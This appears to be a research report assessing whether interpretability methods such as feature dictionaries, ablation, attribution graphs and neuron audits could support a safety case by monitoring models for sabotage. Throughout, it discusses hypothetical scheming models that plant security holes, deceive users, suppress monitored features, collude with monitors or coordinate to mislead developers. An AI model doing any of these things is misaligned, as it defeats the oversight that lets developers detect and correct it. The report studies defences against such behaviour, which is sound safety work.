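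Even without such training, a very capable model might work out how to control its own activations. The sketch says this is far beyond plausible capabilities, but concedes that a real safety case would have to justify the claim. One commenter proposed a test that researchers could run immediately. They would ask Anthropic's model Claude to write a travel guide to San Francisco while activating its Golden Gate Bridge feature as little as possible, then check whether larger models do this better. If they do, the developer would have to repeat the test for every new model.

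### Why ablation does not establish necessity

The monitoring claim is about all possible sabotage. If $c_f(s)$ is the highest reading of feature $f$ during an act of sabotage $s$, and $t$ is the level at which the alarm goes off, the claim is:

$$\text{for every act of sabotage } s,\ \text{some monitored feature } f \text{ has } c_f(s) > t.$$

In other words, an active monitored feature is *necessary* for sabotage. A feature would be *sufficient* if sabotage always followed when it was active. If a feature is necessary but not sufficient, the monitor catches every act of sabotage but also raises false alarms. If it is sufficient but not necessary, every alarm is correct, but the monitor misses some sabotage. A safety case can still work with a moderate number of false alarms, so it mainly needs the features to be necessary.

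If raising a feature makes the model misbehave, that is evidence that the feature is sufficient for the misbehaviour, which does little to support this argument. Ablation is more relevant because it tests whether the feature is necessary. In the sketch, deactivating the features of concern prevented the harmful behaviour in all the model organisms, so the features were necessary for the behaviour in those cases.

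Those cases don't establish that the same holds in all cases. Suppose researchers train a model to plant a security hole in code whenever a certain phrase appears, and find that it stops doing so when they ablate a feature for "hide this from the user". That model needed the feature to plant the hole, at least on the prompts they tried. Another model might plant the same hole because it is following an instruction in poisoned training data, without representing the user. Researchers can't infer from the first experiment how the second model works, or what the first model would do on a different kind of prompt.

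Soon after the sketch appeared, a critic objected that some unknown combination of other features might produce sabotage, that the inspectors might have missed relevant features, or that the sabotage might come from a mechanism that isn't well described as features. The critic accepted that ablation provides some evidence about which features contribute to sabotage, but could not see how it would provide strong evidence, let alone near certainty. The critic also expected this evidence to weaken as models improved, because a more intelligent system could presumably commit sabotage in more ways.

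Ablation can mislead even about the cases tested. It sets a feature's reading to zero, but the alarm goes off only above $t$. If a model carries out its plan with the feature at 0.3 and $t$ is 1, ablation will stop the sabotage even though the sabotage would not have set off the alarm. Ablation can also stop sabotage by removing a general ability. Ablating a feature that the model needs for all programming would prevent it from planting a security hole, so that feature would pass the test too. Developers can check for the first problem by recording the readings during the sabotage, and for the second by confirming that the ablated model still does honest work.

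These checks don't help with sabotage that works in a way nobody has seen. The monitoring claim therefore still needs a form of completeness, although a weaker one than the 2022 proposal needed. The dictionary can omit any number of harmless features, and even some dangerous ones, as long as every way the model could carry out sabotage involves at least one feature on the watch list.

### Finding a feature that is almost never active

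Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, asked how anyone would find features of high concern. By definition, they are very rarely active in harmless use, or the developer would have to withdraw the model. But dictionary learning generally finds only features that are active on some of its training inputs. If a feature is active on one word fragment in ten billion, there is about a 90% chance that it won't be active on any of the billion fragments used to train an autoencoder.

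Inspectors would therefore have to activate the feature on purpose. Goldowsky-Dill went through several ways of doing this:

- They could learn the features from the model as it was before safety training, and hope that they transfer to the finished model.
- They could record the model's activations on transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not write. But a model may represent reading about a plan differently from making one.
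- They could instruct the model to behave badly. This probably can't be enough, because a model fit for release shouldn't take catastrophic actions even when someone tells it to.
- They could perturb the model, perhaps by steering related features. It is unclear how to apply a dictionary learned from a steered model to the same model without steering.

All of these methods assume that the feature is also active when the model misbehaves on its own in real use. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers might gather enough evidence to consider this likely, but would struggle to be highly confident. The problem is easier for features of medium concern, because inspectors can find them in harmless settings. A deception feature found in role-play or the party game Mafia, where players have to lie, might also be active when the model assures a programmer that sabotaged code is safe, but researchers would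 still have to confirm this by experiment.

Goldowsky-Dill also suggested working through concrete scenarios, such as a monitoring model colluding with the model it is supposed to watch, and asking how inspectors would learn the relevant feature in each. Researchers can already make suitable model organisms for some scenarios, such as poisoned training data, but a realistic model that schemes against its developer would be much harder to make, and waiting to catch a real one would be risky.

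Grosse agreed that finding features of high concern was an open problem and that it was "not obvious whether this will be achievable". Grosse suggested that if no single feature was a good enough sign of harmful intent, the monitor could use circuits or a rule that combines features. For example, the alarm might go off when a feature for intending to carry out a harmful plan is active and features that attribute the thought to a fictional character are not.

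Such a rule would remove many false alarms caused by people writing thrillers. It would also create a new way to miss sabotage, since a model that represented its own plan as part of a story would not set off the alarm. The developer would now need two features to be reliable. Whenever the model has a real plan to cause harm, the feature for harmful plans would have to be active and the one for fiction inactive.

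### An estimate of 80% detection

Another commenter responded to the objection about ablation by considering a feature that was necessary for every case of *defection* (turning against the developer) in a diverse and realistic set of model organisms. Researchers would also have to have found it with very little optimisation on those cases. The commenter would be fairly confident (more than about 80%) that such a feature would catch any particular attempt by a scheming ASL-4 model in deployment. If the developer could then prove what the model had done and shut it down, this would cut the risk from the deployment by more than a factor of five.

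The condition about optimisation matters because in a large dictionary some features are likely to look like good detectors by coincidence. Suppose an inspector has ten transcripts of defection, ten harmless ones, and a million meaningless features that are each active in half of all transcripts at random. The chance that a given feature is active in all ten defections and in none of the harmless transcripts is one in $2^{20}$, or about one in a million. An inspector who searched the whole dictionary would expect to find about one such feature by luck, and it would do no better than chance on the next transcript.

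Anthropic has shown one way to avoid this, using probes on *sleeper agents*, model organisms that behave normally until a trigger appears. The probes detected the sleeper agents even though they were fitted only on yes/no answers to simple questions, with no examples of the trigger or the defection. Another reader of the sketch noted that a developer could replace the features with probes like these, since the argument depends much more on how well the monitor performs than on how it works.

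The commenter had three main worries about the estimate. Researchers seemed unlikely to find a feature that met both conditions, and if they did, it might raise too many false alarms. The model organisms might also be sabotaging the experiment by coordinating to route their defections through one feature so that the developer would trust that feature. The commenter thought this would be hard for a model at ASL-4 but that the developer would have to test for it.

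The 80% figure is a personal judgement that nobody has measured. The remaining doubt is mostly about whether the feature works on the new model at all, so repeated attempts don't make detection much more likely. If the feature doesn't work, the monitor will miss the third attempt for the same reason as the first. If the monitor instead had an independent 80% chance of catching each attempt, a model that tried three times would go undetected only 0.8% of the time.

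### What a clean inspection is worth

A detection rate of 80% means a miss rate of 20%. Suppose that before the inspection a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model has a hidden flaw, and that the inspection wrongly flags 10% of sound models. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance of a flaw is

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.20}{0.05 \times 0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.010}{0.865} \approx 1.2\%.$$

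Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would be flawed and 950 sound. The inspection would pass 10 of the flawed models and 855 of the sound ones, so 10 of the 865 that passed would be flawed. It would flag the other 135, of which 40 (about 30%) would be flawed.

Whether 1.2% is low enough depends on the stakes. Feakins and colleagues describe safety assurance as concerned with confidence in *sufficient* risk reduction, so the developer needs a target to compare the number with. The example case by Buhl and colleagues uses a target of a one-in-ten-million chance of killing a thousand people or more in a year. A model with a 1.2% chance of a hidden flaw would meet that target only if a flawed model had less than about a one in 116,000 chance of causing that many deaths in a year. This might be plausible for a minor flaw, or for a model under strict outside controls, but very hard to argue for a capable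 model that was trying to do harm.

The developer's response to an alarm also affects the result. Suppose the 5% is the chance that something in the training recipe causes the flaw every time. The first model sets off the alarm, so the developer makes a small change that doesn't address the cause and trains another, which passes. If each new model has a fresh 20% chance of hiding the flaw, the chance that the second model is flawed is

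$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.80 \times 0.20}{0.05 \times 0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.10 \times 0.90} \approx 8.6\%.$$

After two alarms and then a clean result, it is about 43%. The final inspection report would look the same however many alarms came before it, so a safety case has to include the inspections that earlier models failed. The rule to go back to a weaker model avoids this problem, as long as the developer doesn't treat the alarm as a bug to fix and try again.

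### How many model organisms a developer would need

So far the miss rate has been an assumption. To measure it, a developer would try the monitor on model organisms and count the misses. If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent organisms is $(1-m)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $m$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

With 30 organisms and no misses, the bound is about 9.5%. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 organisms with no misses, or 473 with one miss. The sketch has three organisms, which give a bound of 63%. One reader remarked that three examples provide little statistical power, and guessed that even after three successes the monitoring would have roughly a one in three chance of failing completely in deployment.

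The table shows the chance that a model has a hidden flaw after a clean inspection, for several miss rates. The false alarm rate on sound models is still 10%. Except for the assumed 20%, each miss rate is the highest one consistent with the number of successes shown.

| Chance of a flaw beforehand | Miss rate 63% (3 organisms) | Miss rate 20% (assumed) | Miss rate 9.5% (30 organisms) | Miss rate 1% (299 organisms) |
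|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70% | 0.22% | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 0.55% | 0.06% |
| 20% | 15% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 0.28% |

The starting estimate of how likely a model is to have hidden flaws matters about as much as the miss rate, and model organisms can't provide it. If one expert thinks hidden flaws arise in 1% of models and another thinks 20%, they can agree completely about the inspection and still differ by a factor of more than twenty on how likely the model is to be flawed.

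All of these bounds assume that the organisms resemble the real flaw, and *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* lists the possibility that they don't as a limitation. Suppose the developer has tested 299 organisms without a miss, but one in five real flaws is unlike any of the organisms and the monitor misses all of those. The overall miss rate is then $0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.01$, or 20.8%. With a starting estimate of 5%, a clean inspection leaves a 1.2% chance of a flaw, the same as with the commenter's guess of 80%.

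The organisms also have to be independent. If a developer makes 30 of them from three training recipes, with ten small variations on each, and every variation on a recipe activates the same features, the experiment is closer to three tests than to thirty, and the bound should be nearer to 63% than to 9.5%.

The sketch partly addresses this with *red-blue games*, in which a red team tries to produce a model that can defect in a specific context without detection, and a blue team tries to catch it. The red team has a reason to look for unusual flaws, so catching all of its models is stronger evidence than catching model organisms that the blue team made itself. However, the result depends on the red team's skill, and there is no formula for comparing the flaws in its models with those that ordinary training might produce. Blind audits, in which inspectors search for a planted objective without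 being told what it is, come closest to a real measurement.

### False alarms over millions of sessions

The 10% false-alarm rate applied to whole models. A deployed monitor checks individual sessions, and a popular model has very many. Suppose users hold ten million harmless sessions with a sound model, and a feature of high concern is wrongly active in one session in 100,000. The detector would be impressively accurate, but it would raise about 100 false alarms. If "a handful" means five, the developer would have to withdraw the model after roughly 600,000 sessions.

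To keep the chance of withdrawing a sound model at 10%, the developer could allow an average of only about 3.2 false alarms in the ten million sessions, or roughly one per 3.2 million sessions, if the alarms are independent. The monitor takes a reading at every word fragment, so in sessions of 5,000 fragments each, it would take 50 billion readings and could raise only about one false alarm per 16 billion. The limit would become stricter as the number of sessions grew.

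Features of medium concern lead to a review instead of a withdrawal, so more false alarms are acceptable, but a person has to review each one. Suppose that ten of the ten million sessions contain real sabotage, and that the monitor catches eight of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The reviewers would receive about 10,000 alarms, of which about one in 1,250 would be real. At ten minutes per session, they would need almost 1,700 hours to find eight cases, and after a thousand false alarms they might well stop looking carefully.

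The developer could reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but would then miss more sabotage. Suppose that, in the earlier calculation, a higher threshold removed every false alarm but doubled the miss rate to 40%. A clean inspection would then be weaker evidence of safety, because the chance of a hidden flaw after one would rise from 1.2% to 2.1%.

The withdrawal rule can also be too lenient. A model that attempted sabotage in only two of the ten million sessions would stay under the limit even if the monitor caught both attempts. The developer would see perhaps five alarms, three of them false, and would learn of the sabotage only if the reviewers recognised the two that were real.

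## How much of Claude 3 Sonnet a feature dictionary captured

A monitor like the one in Grosse's sketch can only track features that are in the dictionary. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May 2024, six months before the sketch, was the first large measurement of how much a dictionary contains. It describes sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's mid-sized commercial model. Researchers had previously used the method on much smaller models, and nobody knew whether it would work on a commercial one. It worked in that many of the features had clear meanings and steering them changed the model's behaviour as expected, but the dictionaries were far from complete.

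### One layer, three dictionaries

The team trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, all on activations from halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. This choice also reduced the computation needed. However, even a perfect dictionary would have described only that one layer. The team also suspected that models spread some features over several layers. If so, nobody can properly interpret those features from the middle layer alone.

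On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each word fragment, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. *Variance explained* compares the squared error of the reconstruction with how far activations typically lie from their average, $\bar{x}$:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

A score of 65% leaves 35% unexplained. These percentages are of squared length, so the missing part is typically about 0.59 times as long as the activation's distance from the average. In the toy example with French and deceit, the missing 6% contained an entire concept.

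Many features were also never active on a sample of ten million word fragments, and the team called these *dead*. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live features. The team expected that better training could reduce the number of dead features. However, the test can't distinguish a useless feature from one for something very rare. A feature that is active on one fragment in a billion would have about a 99% chance of being counted as dead.

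### The missing London boroughs

To find what a feature dictionary is missing, one needs to know what it should contain, so the team used information the model evidently had. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs when asked, and tens of streets in many of them, so it had to represent the boroughs somehow.

The team looked for a concept's feature by giving the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and taking the five features most active on the last word fragment. Claude explained what each feature responded to, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept. "Mid-20th century physicists" would not have counted for Feynman, but "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just have passed.

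Even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs, so roughly 13 were missing. A test like this can reveal gaps but can't confirm that there are none, and it only works for knowledge that the model will display on request. Inspectors therefore can't use it to check whether the dictionary covers aims that a model conceals.

The team then looked at which concepts had features. Chemical elements that came up often in the training text almost always had one, and rarely mentioned elements did not. The same was true of cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. If $N$ is the number of live features in a dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency in the text was roughly

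$$\text{frequency} \approx \frac{1}{N}.$$

The measured threshold was consistently a little lower than this. When the team multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live features, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. The table shows the rule applied to each dictionary.

| Features trained | Share dead | Live features | Frequency that gives an even chance of a feature |
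|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | about 1 in 1.0 million fragments |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | about 1 in 2.7 million fragments |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | about 1 in 12 million fragments |

By the same rule, finding a concept that occurs once in a billion word fragments would take a dictionary with about a billion live features. The compute needed to train a dictionary depends on the number of features multiplied by the amount of training. If the autoencoder has to see each concept a fixed number of times, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features, so the compute grows with the square of that number. Going from 12 million live features to a billion is an 83-fold increase, so it would take about 7,000 times as much compute for one layer.

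The team thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. Finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training Claude had, and they considered this untenable without far more efficient algorithms. They had no estimate of how many features there were, and did not know how they would tell when they had found them all.

### Why rarity is worst for safety

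A safety case may depend on the features a dictionary misses, which matter least for most research because they represent things that seldom come up. The model in the previous section attempts sabotage in two of ten million sessions, each 5,000 word fragments long. If a feature for sabotage is active for 100 fragments in each attempt, it is active on one fragment in 250 million. Under the rule, the dictionary would then need about 250 million live features, 21 times as many as Anthropic's largest, and would take roughly 430 times as much compute to build. Inspectors also have to build the dictionary before the model is in use, when it may not have attempted any sabotage.

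This calculation applies the rule far beyond the concepts for which the team established it, which were ones that a single unambiguous word can express. A model's intentions can't be expressed that way. A concept without its own feature can also be represented by a combination of other features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Inspectors could look for such combinations, but the number of them would be enormous, which was already a problem for the 2022 proposal.

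Models may also rarely deceive, even though people often write about deceit. The largest dictionary had one feature for treacherous turns and another for biding one's time, both active on film dialogue and other ordinary writing. The dictionary's training text had no conversations in the format that Claude's users see, but the team had some reason to think that features learned from such text could work elsewhere. A feature for security vulnerabilities responded both to discussions of them and to actual vulnerable code, and features learned only from text also responded to images. The team hoped that if the training text included abstract discussion of safety concerns, the resulting features would respond to specific instances too. But they noted that an "affirmative safety case" based on interpretability would need the analysis to hold on unfamiliar inputs. Google DeepMind later tested whether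 features for harmful intent are reliable on such inputs.

Inspectors could also change the training data. In a reply to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online critique, one reader pointed out that an autoencoder finds the features of whatever data it is trained on, and described training one only on chess games. Inspectors could train one on text full of deception, so that a concept that appears in one in a billion fragments of ordinary text might appear in one in a thousand. A much smaller dictionary could then include it. But the inspectors would have to know which danger to collect text about, and not needing to know this was the main advantage of a dictionary over a probe.

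### What the reconstruction leaves out

Besides variance explained, researchers often measure how much worse a model gets when they replace its activations with the dictionary's reconstructions. They use the model's *cross-entropy loss*, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the word fragment that actually comes next. The share of the loss recovered is

$$\frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

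where the three losses are for the model with that layer's activations removed, with reconstructions in their place, and with nothing changed.

Suppose these losses are 10, 2.2 and 2.0. The dictionary then recovers 97.5% of the loss, but the remaining rise of 0.2 still lowers the model's probability for the correct next fragment by about 18% on a typical fragment. The average loss also reveals almost nothing about rare concepts. If a missing concept matters on one fragment in a billion and raises the loss there by 10, the average rises by 0.00000001, which nobody would notice even if the model began to sabotage something at that fragment.

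*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies the error left over when a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations. It describes an earlier finding that these errors damage the model's predictions more than random changes of the same size, which suggested that the errors were removing something especially important. The effect disappeared when later researchers compared the errors with more realistic changes, which move one real activation towards another.

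Their own experiments used three open models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and one from Meta's Llama 3.1. For each autoencoder, they looked for the table of numbers $B$ that best predicts the error from the original activation, and split the error into two parts:

$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(x - \hat{x} - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

About half of the error was linearly predictable, although the share varied a lot between autoencoders. Random noise could not be predicted this way. This suggests that there are whole regions of activation space that the autoencoders mostly fail to learn. Large autoencoders also tended to do badly on the same passages as small ones.

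The team compared dictionaries whose sizes differed by orders of magnitude in the middle layers of the Gemma models, keeping the number of active features about the same. As the dictionaries grew, the linear error shrank but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. If this trend continues, adding features will reduce the total error towards a level above zero.

The evidence is mostly against the explanation that the nonlinear error consists of features the autoencoders have yet to learn. Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of one dictionary's error. The one for the nonlinear part did modestly worse, leaving 59% of the variance unexplained compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were somewhat harder to interpret. A better method of choosing which features to activate lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5%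 but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

The nonlinear error still affects the model's predictions. When the researchers added each part of the error back to the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. A safety case therefore can't treat the nonlinear part as noise, and training a larger dictionary may not remove it. However, the floor is an extrapolation, and in some other layers the nonlinear error fell a little as dictionaries grew. It also fell when more features could be active at once, but this made the description less sparse.

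### A correct label that misses cases

Even if a dictionary has a low error and an entry for the right concept, that entry can be inactive when the concept is present. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call one form of this problem *feature absorption*. It occurs when one concept always comes with a more general one. For example, the word "short" always starts with S.

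To simplify their example, suppose the direction for "starts with S" is (1, 0) and the direction for "is the word *short*" is (0, 1). The autoencoder described earlier used the same directions to read activations and to rebuild them, but many later ones learn a separate set for each. With separate sets, both of the following dictionaries are possible.

| Word | Activation | Readings without absorption (S, *short*) | Readings with absorption (S, *short*) |
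|---|---|---|---|
| sun | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| short | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

In the dictionary with absorption, the entry for "short" rebuilds activations along the direction (0.71, 0.71), so a reading of 1.41 gives (1, 1). The S entry's reading is the activation's first number minus its second, which is 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short". Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly, but the readings for "short" add up to 2 without absorption and 1.41 with it, so the sparsity penalty favours the dictionary with absorption.

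The same failure could occur with "the model is deceiving someone" in place of "starts with S", and "the model is hiding a security hole in code" in place of "short". If hiding a security hole always involves deceiving someone, the deception entry could be inactive when the model hides one. The active entry might have a label about code, so nobody would have put it on a watch list for deceit. Inspectors would have good reason to trust the deception entry, because it would work on the other examples they tried.

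Chanin and colleagues found a real version of the S example in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. One entry looked like a detector for words starting with S, and scored 0.81 on a measure that combines false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect. It was inactive on "short", even though the model could spell the word and a probe detected that it started with S. An entry for "short" was active instead, and ablating it strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. Ablating the same entry without its "starts with S" component had no significant effect, so the entry had been supplying the information about the letter.

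They detected absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity was not enough to fix it. None of the autoencoders from Google's collection matched a simple probe at identifying first letters. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in a toy setting with one general and one specific feature, so it follows from the training objective. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) mentions the Matryoshka autoencoder, a newer design meant to reduce absorption by training small dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

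First letters are a convenient test because anyone can look up the right answer. Inspectors looking for deceit would have to find the missed cases without known answers to check against.

### No single list to complete

Anthropic's three dictionaries gave some reason to doubt that a model has one correct list of features. This report has so far assumed that it does, by using "complete" to mean that a dictionary contains all of the model's features. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each more specific. Near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest.

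Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries more systematically. They call a set of features *canonical* if it is unique, complete, and made up of units that can't be broken down further. Their main experiments used eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, for GPT-2 Small, an old and very small language model.

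Their first method was to add a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature contributed information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and adding the feature counted it twice. The larger dictionaries had features of both kinds, and the first kind showed that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Some features in the larger dictionaries also resembled several features of a smaller one at once, as if "blue" and "square" had been merged into "blue square", so a larger dictionary was not just a smaller one with extra entries. Smith had predicted this, using coloured shapes as an example.

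The second method was to train a new autoencoder on the feature directions of an existing one to see whether they would break down further, and they often did. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into features including ones for scientists, Germany and famous people. Leask and colleagues concluded that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and that training larger autoencoders is unlikely to produce a canonical set of features, and they weren't sure whether such a set exists.

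A developer who claims to have checked every feature would therefore have to say which dictionary the features came from, and why another dictionary would not have changed the conclusion. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* took 22 safety-related features from Anthropic's smallest dictionary, looked for related ones in the largest, and found them for only 7. The count is one person's judgement, and some of the other 15 may have split into narrower features. Still, an inspector who had listed features to watch for using the smallest dictionary could not have assumed that the largest would contain them all. Costa and Tolooshams also cite several studies in which different training runs produced different dictionaries.

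Dictionaries can still be useful. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that best suits the task. This is reasonable advice for someone who wants to find a particular problem or needs one good detector, but it doesn't help with the 2022 proposal, which depended on listing every feature.

### From features to the computation

Even a perfect dictionary would only describe what is in the model's activations. The third level of completeness requires explaining how the model gets from input to output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, tried to do this for individual prompts in an 18-layer research model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

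In most layers of a language model, *attention* moves information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons then processes the information at each position. The team trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and helps predict the outputs of the neuron blocks at that layer and later ones. Replacing the neurons with these predictions produces a *replacement model*, which computes with features and the original attention. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

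The best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next word fragment as the original on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy prompts, the team used only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Errors build up because each layer works on the slightly wrong output of the layers before it. As a rough illustration, if each of the 17 layers with neurons had an independent 96% chance of preserving the right answer, all 17 would preserve it only half the time.

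To study a particular prompt, the team therefore corrected the replacement. They recorded the original model's attention, kept it fixed, and added the exact error back at every layer. This *local replacement model* always gives the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee the match, it is not evidence that anyone understands how the original produced its output. Ameisen and colleagues also warn that the corrected model may reach the same output by a different mechanism. They checked for this by changing some features and observing whether the others responded as predicted. The results were generally consistent with the predictions, with some deviations.

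An *attribution graph* represents the computation, with arrows showing how much each feature, input fragment or error term contributes to later features and to the output. No arrows lead into an error term, because the causes of the error are unexplained. Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on these terms. The *completeness score* is the share of incoming contributions that come from features or input fragments rather than error terms, with more weight on the parts of the graph that influence the output most. The stricter *replacement score* counts only paths that run all the way from the input to the output, not those that start at an error term.

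The completeness and replacement scores can differ widely. In a graph with a single chain of four steps, where errors supply 20% of the contribution at each step, the completeness score is 80%. The replacement score is only $0.8^4$, or about 41%, because that is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the input. A safety case that needs to explain why a model did something depends on the replacement score, which falls as the chain of reasoning gets longer.

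A person also has to be able to read the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the team removes the least important parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

Holding attention fixed leaves another gap, because the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. In one example, the model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after being given the first letter, N. The graph shows how the other three words led to "DAG", but the word "National" has almost no influence in it. The researchers suspect that its main effect was on attention. If a model behaved differently because it paid attention to a sign that it was being tested, the reason could be missing from the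 graph in the same way.

In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the group reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This was a considerable achievement for research, since a single good example can reveal an unknown mechanism. But a safety case that relied on these graphs would leave about three quarters of the prompts unexplained, and each successful graph covers only one prompt.

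Later reviews describe the same gaps. Shi and colleagues list unexplained activations and accumulating replacement errors among these methods' documented failures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists incompleteness as an open problem and warns that safety guarantees based on partial understanding of a model may fail unexpectedly.

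## Reading neurons directly instead of learned features

Dictionaries have gaps because they are approximations trained after the model is finished. Neurons are part of the model itself, so an inspector can list them all. By 2023 much of the field had given up on reading individual neurons, because many of them seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this had been a mistake. Anthropic published a similar argument in November. That month Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the insides of models, announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, that it had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models. If these researchers are right, a safety case could start from a complete list of the units in part of a model, but would still have to show that inspectors understand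 them.

### A list with nothing left out

These neurons sit in blocks called *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), usually one per layer. A block receives a list of numbers $x$, and each of its neurons computes one activation from it. In many current models, the neuron multiplies two readings:

$$a_i(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

Here $g_i$ and $u_i$ are fixed directions. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, so the first reading works as a gate that is almost closed when $g_i \cdot x$ is far below zero. The neuron then multiplies its activation by one fixed vector, $w_i$, and the block's output is the sum over all its neurons:

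$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\,w_i$$

Unlike a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, this sum has no error term, and it holds for every input, including untested ones. The list of neurons is also finite. The *Neuron Persona Library* reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, has 442,368 neurons, with 12,288 in each of its 36 layers.

Activations can be negative. If the gate's reading is 2 and the other reading is −1.5, the activation is about −2.6, and the neuron adds a negative multiple of $w_i$. Researchers therefore often treat a neuron as two *poles*, one for each sign, which may have different functions.

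The neurons are by construction a complete account of what these blocks compute, but they are not a list of concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet must have represented the London boroughs missing from Anthropic's dictionary, but it may have done so as patterns across hundreds of neurons. An inspector who examined every neuron could still fail to find the representations of those boroughs.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

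In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website). According to Cammarata, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even on its most generous measure.

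A neuron can respond to several concepts (*polysemanticity*) even without superposition, which many researchers blamed for it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, for example, that a network's features could all be at right angles to one another without lining up with its neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which superposition was impossible and still found polysemantic neurons.

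They explained this with a toy model that has one neuron, either on or off, and four equally common inputs, each with a different correct next word. If the neuron is on only for the first input, the model gets that one right and has to guess among three words for the others, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron is on for the first two inputs, the model always has to guess between two words, but the loss is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours the mixed neuron.

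In the toy model, every pair of inputs is equally similar. A real model could represent related inputs with the same neuron, and the 2026 dispute is largely about whether real models do this.

### Goodfire's evidence

Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a larger open model, that examined what activates each pole and how many jobs it has. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on which activations are considered weak enough to ignore and on what counts as a single job.

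On this account, most apparent mixing comes from *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts responding to related patterns during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think it responded to two unrelated patterns.

Cammarata also reinterprets the best-known examples of tangled neurons, which come from an image-recognition network called InceptionV1. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature as a combination of neurons that later neurons could read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination, and knows of no other published circuit that stores and reads a feature this way. Almost no neurons in the original network's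 last layer were interpretable, but 99–100% were in a version with later improvements to the architecture and the same size and training data.

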